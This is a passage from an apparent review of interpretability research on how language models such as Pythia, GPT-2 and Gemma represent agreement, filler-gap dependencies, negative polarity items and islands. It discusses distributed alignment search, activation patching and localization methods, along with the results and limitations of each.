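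How much this matters depends on the level of description. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who also followed agreement circuits in Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed the same while its components changed. The three-step outline is consistent with this finding, since it describes pythia-1b at both step 2,000 and step 143,000. The outline omits which head carries the number and how many neurons store it, so it remains accurate if either changes. A list of components is accurate only for one model at one point in its training.

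Timkey and Linzen suggest that a head can carry out a syntactic function early in training and later lose it. The history of L15 H7 also makes this more plausible, since the head accounted for half of pythia-1b's agreement gap at step 5,000 and about 4% at the end of training. Timkey and Linzen couldn't look for the same decline in GPT-2's subject heads because OpenAI has not released checkpoints from earlier in GPT-2's training.

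## Testing for one shared filler-gap mechanism

Questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalizations look different and serve different purposes, but many linguistic theories since the 1970s derive them all from one abstract dependency between a filler and a gap. In "Who did the man like?", "The boy who the man liked was late", "It was the boy that the man liked" and "Actually, the boy the man liked", the gap is the empty object position after the verb, and the filler is the earlier phrase that supplies the object. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) also cites experiments in which adults processed several such constructions in similar ways.

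The constructions also differ. Main-clause questions put an auxiliary before the subject ("did the man"), and topicalization has no question word, so a network that learns from text could handle each construction separately. Howitt and colleagues concluded that an LSTM did this, after extra training on one construction didn't help it with another, but their evidence came only from the model's outputs. A more direct test is to take the model's representation of a waiting filler from a question and put it into a sentence that has no filler, such as "It was clear that the man liked". If the constructions share a mechanism, the model should now predict that the sentence ends there, as it would after "It was the boy that the man liked".

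### Learning which direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which part of an activation to swap. Studies of filler-gap dependencies use its simplest version, which learns a single direction a, a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the activation. If b is the activation in the base sentence and s the activation at the same place in the source sentence, the edit is:

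- edited activation = b + (s·a − b·a) × a

The dot product s·a measures how far s lies along the direction a. The edit replaces the base activation's value along a with the source's value and leaves the base activation's components orthogonal to a unchanged.

Suppose a network represents each word by two numbers, and a is (0.6, 0.8). The base, "I know that the man liked", needs an object such as "him" and has activation (2, 1). The source, "I know who the man liked", can end with a full stop and has activation (9, 2).

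- base value along a: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- source value along a: 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7
- edited activation: (2, 1) + (7 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

The edited activation has the source's value along a, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), it keeps the base's value of 1, while the source's value is 6.

Training starts from a random a, applies the edit to a few hundred sentence pairs, and adjusts a to make the source's continuation, here the full stop, more probable. The network's weights stay fixed. Suppose the later layers predict a gap whenever 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second exceeds 5. With a = (0, 1), the edit would produce (2, 2), the sum would be 2.8, and the model would still predict "him". Training therefore moves a towards directions that change the prediction, whereas a probe's direction only has to separate the two kinds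 of sentence.

The usual measure of success is the odds score:

- odds score = log [ (p("him") / p(".")) before the edit × (p(".") / p("him")) after the edit ]

If "him" has a probability of 20% and the full stop 1% before the edit, and they have 3% and 15% afterwards, the score is log(20 × 5) = 4.6. A score of zero means the edit didn't change the odds. When Yao and colleagues swapped their 18-neuron circuit and the agreement gap went from 3.48 to −2.29, the odds score was 5.77. An edit can score higher than replacing the whole sentence would, because the odds score, unlike their sufficiency measure, isn't a share of the difference between the two sentences.

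Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, introduced this score to compare DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction. They built 29 tasks, nearly all from SyntaxGym, a collection of English grammar tests, and ran them on Pythia models of nine sizes. They also included control tasks in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang's, in which the correct continuations were arbitrary words. For example, the target was "dog" instead of "he" after a male name, and "give" instead of "she" after a female name. Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control, so it can exceed the odds score when the edit makes the arbitrary target less probable.

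| Direction chosen by | Odds, Pythia-1b | Selectivity, Pythia-1b | Odds, Pythia-6.9b | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Largest variation in the activations | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS scored about three times as high as the linear probe, but it was less selective in both models. It even found directions that changed the output of an untrained pythia-1b. A high odds score therefore shows that some direction at that location can control the output, but part of that control can come from the search for the direction.

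One task in *CausalGym* uses sentences such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". In the trained pythia-1b, swaps worked at the filler, at several intermediate words and at the end. At training step 2,000, they worked only at the filler, the "the" after it and the last word. After step 10,000, they also worked at the main verb. The model first moved the information almost directly to where it was needed, and later passed it through more of the words in between.

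### Seven constructions

In 2025, Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to test whether a direction learned from some filler-gap constructions works in others. The table shows their seven constructions, with the expected next word in brackets. The last column shows how many examples of each they counted in 16,622 annotated web sentences.

| Construction | With a filler | Without | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
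| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] | 308, both embedded types together |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] | (as above) |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] | 504 |
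| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] | 6 |

Two controls test whether a learned direction does something more general than represent fillers. One is subject-verb agreement over a similar distance, as in "The boy that the man liked [is]" and "The boys that the man liked [are]". The other has the same continuations as the filler-gap sentences but no filler, as in "Last night some man ran [.]" and "Yesterday that boy liked [him]". A direction that only made a full stop more probable than "him" would have the same effect in these sentences.

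Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction at every layer and every word from the filler onwards in Pythia-1.4b, training on six constructions and testing on the seventh. At every word position in single-clause sentences, and nearly every position in two-clause sentences, the directions affected the held-out construction significantly more than they affected either control. Results were similar in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions. A direction learned without any clefts could therefore make the model expect a gap in a cleft, which would not be expected if the constructions had separate mechanisms.

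Transfer was uneven in ways that a purely syntactic account would not predict. Boguraev and colleagues varied whether the missing object was a person or a thing, which changes "who" to "what" but, in standard theories, does not change the structure. Transfer was stronger when the training and test sentences matched in animacy. At the verb, where the odds score averaged about 9, matching animacy added about 4.3 points, while including the tested construction in the training set added about 0.5, which was not significantly different from zero.

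They compare this with an effect in human speech, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily when its words recur. The test sentences could also be a cause. The continuation without a gap was usually "him" when the missing object was a person and "it" when it was a thing, so a direction that training had fitted partly to "him" would do worse on sentences that end in "it". The animacy effect was largest at the verb, right before the prediction, where such a fit would show most.

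Boguraev and colleagues also trained on one construction at a time to find out which ones transfer most widely. Directions learned from frequent constructions tended to carry over to others, although this relationship was weak. Rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned on other constructions. They propose that a model sees enough examples of a frequent construction to develop a robust mechanism for it, and that rare constructions then depend on the mechanisms of similar, more frequent ones.

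Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent but transferred poorly, and topicalization is rare but benefited little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the others. For instance, only topicalization has an ordinary noun phrase as its filler. The explanation is plausible, and their regressions show more transfer between similar constructions. But many explanations could fit data from seven constructions, and two of the counts are only 6.

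A final experiment tested the dependency over a longer distance. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the gap is in a lower clause than the filler. Theories of grammar treat this as the same dependency found in single-clause sentences, so a direction learned from those sentences should also work here. It worked up to "the nurse", where the sentence still looks like it has a single clause. Its effect dropped sharply at "said" and recovered only gradually towards "liked".

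The direction might therefore represent "a gap may come soon", which is narrower than "a filler still has no gap". Both descriptions fit "I know who the man liked" equally well, but at "said that", a filler still has no gap and none can come for several words. These directions do not provide the variable a grammar needs, one that stays constant through such a stretch, as the subject's number does in the long-range units of Lakretz's LSTM.

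### Three attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, raise two objections to the 2025 study. First, editing the residual stream doesn't show which components wrote the information there, and two constructions might produce similar residual streams with different heads. Second, DAS learns its direction from examples, and the study's test sentences came from the same templates as its training sentences, so a direction fitted to those words and templates could pass the test.

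Kumon and Yanaka therefore relied mainly on activation patching, which involves no training. They used the same seven constructions, but with a vocabulary of 4,275 words and several fillers and continuations for each construction. As a control, they used sentences about facts, such as "Paris is the capital of", paired with the same sentence about Rome. The important words are about as far apart in these sentences, but the connection between them isn't grammatical. The researchers patched the residual stream, the MLPs and every attention head, one at a time, in Pythia-1b, larger Pythia models and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

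In Pythia-1b, heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9 (counting from zero) stood out across constructions at the last word before the prediction. The control showed a different pattern. The results suggest that MLPs in the early layers process the filler at its own position, the three heads move the information to the verb, and MLPs in the later layers turn it into a prediction. Twenty real sentences from web text with embedded questions gave the same result. In the larger models too, a small number of heads played this role across constructions.

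The shared mechanism developed at different speeds for different constructions. Scores for questions after "know" had almost reached their final level by step 4,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, while scores for the much rarer pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. These results fit the 2025 proposal that frequency matters, and they also show that rare constructions eventually come to use the same heads.

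Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and ran Pythia-1b on BLiMP. Strengthening the heads raised accuracy on most of the filler-gap sets that weren't already near the maximum. These included sets with gaps in subject position and after prepositions, although Kumon and Yanaka had found the heads using only missing objects. The result makes it less likely that the heads only recognise one template.

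Other categories also improved, including islands, pronoun binding and subject-verb agreement. All the gains in agreement came from sentences where a prepositional phrase or relative clause containing a distractor noun separates the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical dependencies in general. That could help explain how Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit in the same model selects the right noun, since heads in layers 7 and 9 run early enough to influence the circuit's layer-13 head.

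No experiment has tested this link, however, and there is a more modest explanation. Strengthening heads that copy information from earlier words could help with any test that depends on an earlier word. Kumon and Yanaka compared the scaled model only with the same model at other strengths, not with one in which they had scaled three other heads. The same method brought a smaller gain on a different kind of task, HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. When they strengthened the filler-gap heads of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters by 50%, its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%.

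### No single mechanism for "any"

Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as negation. A sentence can begin with "No student has liked any", but it can begin with "The student has liked any" only if something unusual follows. Questions, conditionals, superlatives and phrases with "only" also allow these words.

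In 1979, the linguist William Ladusaw proposed that these contexts all allow an inference from a general term to a more specific one. For example, "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". Linguists call such contexts *downward entailing*. Questions don't fit this account well, and later theories distinguish several kinds of context. But the simple account predicts that a network computes whether a context is downward entailing and uses that one property to license "any" everywhere. In 2021, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues reported evidence for such a mechanism in a two-layer LSTM.

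Kumon and Yanaka had to change the odds score for this test. After "I know who the man liked", "him" is ungrammatical, so the ratio between the probabilities of the full stop and "him" reflects the grammar. But after "No student has liked", "some" is nearly as acceptable as "any", so the ratio between their probabilities mostly reflects word choice. Kumon and Yanaka therefore compared the probability of the same word, "any" or "ever", in the two sentences of a pair and measured how much patching closed the difference.

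Kumon and Yanaka found no pattern that all eight contexts shared. With "no", the information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts, and the most influential heads and MLPs for conditionals differed from those for superlatives. This counts against the idea that Pythia-1b computes a single logical property and looks it up whenever it might produce "any". They suggest that the model has to combine the syntax of each context with the meaning of its licensing word, and that this combination varies.

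The contrast with filler-gap dependencies is the most useful part of the result, because it shows that activation patching doesn't find a shared mechanism for every family of constructions that linguists group together. But the test sentences may exaggerate the contrast. All seven filler-gap templates end in a short subject followed by a verb without its object. The templates for "any" have more varied endings, as in "The host will sleep if the guest eats" and "These are all of the students who showed". Some of the differences between their patching patterns may therefore come from these endings. A fairer comparison would give all eight contexts the same ending.

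### What remains of the 2025 result

Kumon and Yanaka also evaluated DAS itself by training it on six filler-gap constructions, as in the 2025 study, and testing it on the seventh. DAS worked when the test sentences used the same vocabulary and template as the training sentences, but it failed to generalise to new words and a new template. Activation patching gave consistent results on both test sets. DAS also underestimated the importance of the attention output in the early and middle layers, where patching located the mechanism.

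This weakens the 2025 study's conclusions that depend on what the learned direction represents. If a direction stops working when the words and template change, it doesn't correspond to "filler waiting for a gap" in a linguist's sense. Similarly, in the paper that introduced DAS, a direction that seemed to encode whether one word entails another turned out to be made up of representations of the individual words. The finer results, including the order of sources and sinks and the size of the animacy effect, are also in doubt because they compare odds scores that may partly measure how well a direction fits a vocabulary.

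The conclusion that the constructions share machinery still holds, and a method that involves no learning now supports it too. The 2025 controls also remain relevant. The directions had little effect on sentences with the same continuations but no filler, so DAS had not simply found a switch from "him" to a full stop. Following Kumon and Yanaka, Boguraev and colleagues have since added a control to their study of fifteen languages. They kept the contexts but replaced the continuations with new grammatical ones, and the directions still mostly worked better than on unrelated material. This answers the concern that the directions depend on particular output words, but not the concern that they may fail on new templates.

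Neither method is enough to establish a single shared variable. Kumon and Yanaka found that the same heads matter in questions and clefts, but a head can carry one kind of information in a question and another in a cleft. Their patching cannot rule this out, because it replaced each head's whole output and always took the replacement from the other sentence of the same pair. Boguraev and colleagues did transfer content between constructions, but the directions they used may be tied to a narrow set of sentences.

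An experiment combining the two would take the output of the three heads in a question and put it into a cleft that has no filler. Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS agreed better with patching when applied to individual heads, which is a hint that this could work. Training DAS on individual heads with varied words and templates would be a further improvement.

Even a successful transfer would probably be partial. Boguraev and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. The model may have learned a noisy version of the linguists' rule, or the rule may be less uniform in people than theories assume. Their data aren't enough to tell which is right, because no comparable intervention on human brains exists.

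### With a child's share of text

The Pythia models were trained on far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair looked for the shared mechanism in a model from the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models on about 100 million words, an estimate of what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. The text includes speech to children and subtitles from children's television. The model has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, and the challenge released copies of it saved during training. For 19 of these copies, Desai and Nair trained DAS directions on main-clause questions and on topicalization, which almost never occurs in speech to children.

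The table gives the odds scores after 100 million words.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions transferred between the constructions, but less well than within one. Matching animacy helped here too, by 0.67 points on average. Topicalization was the better source, although Desai and Nair had predicted the reverse because questions are frequent and the 2025 study had found that frequent constructions make good sources. They suggest that questions developed a more specialised representation early on. Another possibility is that topicalization is more familiar to the model than its rarity implies. "Actually, the boy the man liked" could also be the beginning of "Actually, the boy the man liked was late", which contains an ordinary relative clause without "who". The model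 may process both in the same way until the sentence ends.

Scores on questions rose from about 0.8 after 1 million words to about 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. Infants show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that a model that only learns to predict words needs far more input than a child, and that children must have biases specific to language.

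The gap in timing depends on some uncertain conversions. Desai and Nair equate 10 million words with the ages from 2 to 5. But a child who hears 100 million words in 12 years at an even rate has heard 10 million by about 14 months and about 12 million by 18 months. Desai and Nair also take their thresholds for weak and strong effects from average scores in *CausalGym*. A score of 3, which they count as weak, still means the edit changes the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations twentyfold. Nobody knows what odds score corresponds to an infant's behaviour in a looking experiment.

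Their experiment also had no control tasks like those in *CausalGym*, and the test sentences used the same templates as the training sentences. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the search. This weakens their evidence for a shared representation but supports their point about data, because correcting for the search could only make the model's progress look slower. The comparison with children shows that a model of this kind learns the dependency gradually and ties it closely to particular constructions. Another general-purpose learner might still do better on the same input.

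### Islands that open by degrees

A shared filler-gap mechanism should also explain why islands block gaps. Boguraev and Mahowald studied this using the coordinated verb phrases whose acceptability varies with the words chosen. They took the 46 phrases with human ratings collected by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, changed them from main-clause questions into embedded ones such as "I know what she looked down and saw", and kept the 33 that suited a left-to-right model.

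For each verb phrase, they computed the licensing interaction introduced by Wilcox and colleagues, which measures how strongly a model connects the filler with the gap. They tested 25 models from five families, with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. The correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the scores account for about 29% to 64% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the model. The table shows six of the verb phrases in the three models whose internals they went on to study.

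| I know what she … | People (1 to 7) | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Qwen2-0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| woke up and smelled | 6.16 | 5.76 | 5.85 | 7.13 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| played soccer and planted | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.80 | −0.57 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

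The models could reach these judgements with a separate mechanism for acceptable coordinations, or by using their ordinary filler-gap mechanism and blocking it to varying degrees. To find out which, Boguraev and Mahowald learned DAS directions from plain embedded questions, such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", and tested them on the coordinated phrases. They subtracted the score of directions trained on the same sentences with the continuations swapped, to correct for the power of the search.

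The directions learned from plain questions worked well in "I saw what she went back and got" and poorly in phrases that people reject. Across the 33 phrases, their odds scores correlated strongly with the licensing interaction. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Replacing the entire "that" sentence with the "what" sentence would give an odds score equal to the licensing interaction, apart from the base of the logarithm, so any edit that transfers a fixed share of the filler's effect must score higher where the interaction is higher. But a direction learned without any coordination also carries a substantial share of the effect, which a separate mechanism for coordinations would not explain.

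Word order adds an argument for blocking. "I saw what she" is the same whether the sentence continues with "looked down and saw" or "picked strawberries and wrote", so a left-to-right model has the same activations at "what" in both cases, and an edit there introduces the same information about a filler. Any difference in the edit's effect must arise at later words, where the model either uses this information or doesn't.

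Boguraev and Mahowald looked for this later step by training new directions on eight phrases that people accept and eight that they reject, keeping some back for testing. These directions made the model expect a gap in a rejected phrase. They also put the remaining phrases in roughly the right order, with phrases that had an intermediate licensing interaction tending to lie between the extremes, even if they weren't used in training. Boguraev and Mahowald compare such a direction to a drawbridge, which can cut an island off or connect it.

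In GPT-2, the directions were effective from the first verb phrase to the last verb, while in Pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b they had little effect before the final position. Boguraev and Mahowald had expected the second verb to be decisive, because only then does it become clear which verb "what" could be the object of. But the first verb phrase already gives a strong clue. A simple classifier that saw only context-free word vectors of the first verb phrase sorted all sixteen phrases correctly, and it sorted 75% correctly with only the first verb. The accepted phrases mostly begin with verbs of movement or posture that take no object, such as "went", "ran" and "sat", so the models may have learned a fact about verbs rather than about islands.

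### From the model back to the theory

Boguraev and Mahowald's last experiment uses a direction inside GPT-2 to propose something about English, whereas nearly all the experiments so far took a construct from linguistics and looked for it in a model. They cut 100,000 random eight-token stretches from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and computed where each one falls along the drawbridge direction in layer 6 at the position of "and". They then read the stretches at the two extremes.

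At the end of the scale that permits gaps, they found phrases such as "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", as well as text with other words in place of "and", such as "to" expressing a purpose or "for" expressing a consequence. At the opposite end, they found "meat and bread" and "books and papers", along with "or", "nor" and commas in lists. They conclude that GPT-2 represents "and" differently in the two cases. In "went home and got", it links two parts of one event, while in "picked strawberries and wrote", it only adds one thing to another. They hypothesize that this difference in meaning is a matter of degree and determines how easily a gap can appear after "and".

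The idea has precedents in linguistics. John Ross, who coined the term "island", noticed in 1967 that "went to the store and bought" is close in meaning to "went to the store to buy", and proposed that such sentences aren't really coordinations. Susan Schmerling argued against this analysis in 1975. In 2002, Andrew Kehler proposed that gaps are possible when the two halves describe a natural sequence of events or a cause and its effect, but not when they're merely parallel. Boguraev and Mahowald found a similar division using a direction optimized only for its effect on GPT-2's predictions. They place the difference in the word "and" itself and treat it as gradual, whereas Ross drew a categorical distinction.

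They describe the evidence as qualitative and noisy, and say that the direction may track something simpler, such as whether the first verb takes an object. The lists suggest a particular alternative, that the direction tracks how likely a noun is to follow "and". In the text at the gap-blocking end of the direction, "and" mostly joins nouns, but in the experimental sentences it always joins verb phrases. GPT-2 has no access to the next word when it processes "and", but the earlier words affect what is likely to follow. After "baked cookies and", another noun could follow, as in "cookies and bread". After "looked down and", a second verb is far more likely. A direction that tracked this difference would sort most of the phrases correctly without representing whether the events are connected.

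Phrases like "drove to the market and bought" distinguish the two explanations, because people accept the gap even though "market" is a noun. If the direction groups them with "looked down and saw", it tracks more than the word before "and". The sixteen training phrases include too few of them to decide between the explanations, but more would be easy to write.

A result from GPT-2 can show that a learner of English text arrives at such a distinction, and it suggests what to look for in people, but it can't show how people represent "and". Boguraev and Mahowald propose experiments on priming, the tendency of a structure to make a similar one easier to process shortly afterwards. If their hypothesis is right, people should process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him", which contains no "and", than like "drank whiskey and ate", which has the same coordinated form.

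## Comparing components across grammatical phenomena and languages

The search for a shared filler-gap mechanism started from constructions that linguists had already grouped together. Researchers can also start from the model, by finding the components that matter for each of dozens of grammatical phenomena and then checking which phenomena share components. If the resulting groups match the linguists' categories, those categories describe the model as well as the language. Comparing components across languages can also indicate whether a multilingual model has one mechanism for agreement or a separate one for each language.

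### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use functional localization to find the parts of a person's brain that handle a particular task. To find regions that process faces, for example, they show the person faces and other objects and look for where activity differs most. Activity common to both conditions, such as the response to seeing any picture, cancels out.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied this method to seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their two conditions were the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP. A unit in their study is one number in the residual stream after one layer. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 34 layers and a stream of 2,560 numbers, so it has 87,040 units. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, they recorded every unit's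 activation at the last token of each sentence, ignored its sign, and computed a t-statistic:

- t = (mean for grammatical sentences − mean for ungrammatical ones) / √(variance₁/n + variance₂/n)

Suppose a unit's activation averages 2.2 in the 1,000 grammatical sentences and 2.0 in the ungrammatical ones, with a variance of 1 in both. Then t is 0.2/√0.002, or about 4.5, so a small difference can give a high t if it is consistent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the 1% of units with the highest t, or 870 units in Gemma.

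The selection is stable. When they split the 1,000 pairs in half and selected units from each half, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and the overlap fell to 1.03%. Units that are merely very active or variable would have been selected in both halves of this control too.

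### Removing the units

To test whether the models' accuracy depends on these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 500 pairs to select the units, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when the same number of random units were set to zero.

The average hides large differences between models. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, between 3.92 and 5.54 in four others, and only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 points. The size of the gap between selected and random units also depends on the edit:

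| Edit | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing 5% of the units damages a model so much that it hardly matters which ones are removed. The last row is harder to interpret because the replacement was the average over all of a model's units. That average is close to zero in most of the models but often not in GPT-2, so using it may have disturbed GPT-2 more than zeroing did.

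Localization can also fail altogether. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for units involved in mathematics and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. For theory of mind, the paper contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs. Across 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, removing the top 1% of units did no more damage than removing random units. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more damage. Removing the units selected for mathematics hurt performance on theory-of-mind tests more than removing the units selected for theory of mind.

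The evidence for grammar is better, since it rests on 500 closely matched pairs per phenomenon, and removing the selected units did more damage on average than removing random ones. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the damage only on the phenomenon they had used to select the units. They did not, for instance, remove the agreement units and test the model on islands, so their ablations don't show that the units are specific to any one phenomenon.

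### Which categories hold together

BLiMP sorts its 67 sets into 12 categories taken from linguistic theory. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the selected units for all 2,211 pairs of sets. The table gives the average percentage of units a set shares with other sets in its category and with sets in other categories.

| Category | Own category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
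| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Anaphor agreement ("himself", "herself") | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Control and raising | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Argument structure | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Islands | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Binding | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Only the three kinds of agreement form clear groups. They also share 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% for non-agreement phenomena. The sets for quantifiers overlap slightly less with each other than with unrelated sets, as do the sets for irregular forms, so neither phenomenon forms a group. Each of these sets has stable units of its own, so the low overlap isn't due to noisy selection. The low figure for negative polarity items fits Kumon and Yanaka's failure to find one mechanism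 behind "any". No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets, although one unit in Gemma was selected for 52 of them.

Some of the coherence of agreement comes from how BLiMP is built. The largest overlap, 86%, is between two determiner-noun sets that test the same rule, one with errors made by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. A category of near-copies will look coherent in any model. But near-copies can't explain the overlap between different kinds of agreement, which is the more interesting finding.

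Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma, and concluded that agreement is a category there too. The Russian figures support this, though less strongly than the English ones. Different kinds of Russian agreement share 22% to 26% of their units with each other, against 16% to 19% with other phenomena. In Chinese, different kinds of agreement share only 0.5% to 2.5%, about the same as they share with other phenomena. The units for number in Chinese pronouns do form a coherent group, with a 32% overlap, but this group shares almost no units with classifiers. A Chinese classifier is a word that links a numeral to a noun, and the choice depends on the noun's meaning, such as whether it names something long or alive. Linguists call both phenomena agreement, but these results don't suggest that Gemma computes them in the same way.

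### What shared units can show

Two phenomena can use the same units for different information. Suppose that agreement depends on the direction (0.6, 0.8) in two units and some other rule on the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both rules use both units, so their overlap is 100%, but the directions are perpendicular and each can change without affecting the other. Two phenomena can also use the same information in different units. If a model stores the subject's number in layer 10 for one construction and copies it to layer 20 for another, the overlap is zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss structure of this kind, which distributed alignment search can find.

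The position of the measurement also matters, because the localizer reads activations at the end of the sentence, after the model has processed the error. Units that respond to "The keys to the cabinet is" at that point may register the error but play no part in choosing "are" over "is". Three kinds of agreement could then share units because all three errors involve a mismatch between two words, even if the model checks each kind differently.

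A control for meaning gives this possibility some support. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. Of the units they selected for this contrast, 13.3% were also agreement units. They conclude that the agreement units mostly capture syntax, because different kinds of agreement share more units than this. But the overlap for anaphor agreement is only slightly higher, at 15.3%, and agreement units overlap more with the units for word changes than with those for other syntactic phenomena. At least some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

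A better test of a shared agreement mechanism would be to remove only the units common to all three kinds of agreement and measure the damage to each kind and to other phenomena. An even better test would be to replace "plural" with "singular" in a subject-verb sentence and in a determiner-noun sentence. If one variable serves all three kinds, the same direction in activation space should work for both.

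### Agreement neurons and heads in several languages

Researchers have used several kinds of intervention to study the same question across languages in multilingual models. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, translated Finlayson's agreement sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They measured each neuron's indirect effect in XGLM, which predicts the next word, and in multilingual BERT, and compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each structure and language.

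Within English, different sentence structures shared many agreement neurons. These barely overlapped with the neurons for frequent word pairs such as "coaxial cable" or for plausible descriptions such as "red apple", so they weren't general detectors of words that go together. Across languages, XGLM's agreement neurons overlapped little, but significantly more than chance. The overlap was no greater for the same structure in two languages than for different structures, which suggests that the few shared neurons serve agreement in general. Most agreement neurons were specific to one language, and in multilingual BERT hardly any were shared across languages.

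Mueller and colleagues also found that output tests can understate what a model represents. In multilingual BERT, swapping all the neurons at once barely changed the preference between verb forms, but swapping only the most helpful ones changed the ratio between the forms by an average factor of about 340. Many other neurons weakly push the other way, as a few do in pythia-1b's agreement circuit.

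Two languages can also share a component that moves information between words. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched the components of Gemma 2B on English and Spanish sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. In both languages, the most influential attention head was head 7 of layer 13. (A head of pythia-1b has the same number by coincidence.) The Gemma head's output separates singular from plural subjects along a single direction. Neuron 2069 in the same layer reads this direction, promoting plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular ones when it is negative. It therefore represents two marked values, unlike the plural detectors in pythia-1b.

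They then took the direction along which the head's output varies most in English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones:

- edited output = original output ± α × English number direction

Adding the English number direction made Gemma prefer a plural verb after a singular Spanish subject, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model's top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. This effect on Spanish verbs is much stronger evidence of sharing than component overlap, because it shows that later layers respond to the signal in the same way in both languages. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the edit fully reversed the preference only after plural subjects. Processing Spanish also involves neurons in a later layer that are specific to languages other than English, so the two languages share the circuit up to the number signal but not all the way to the verb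 form.

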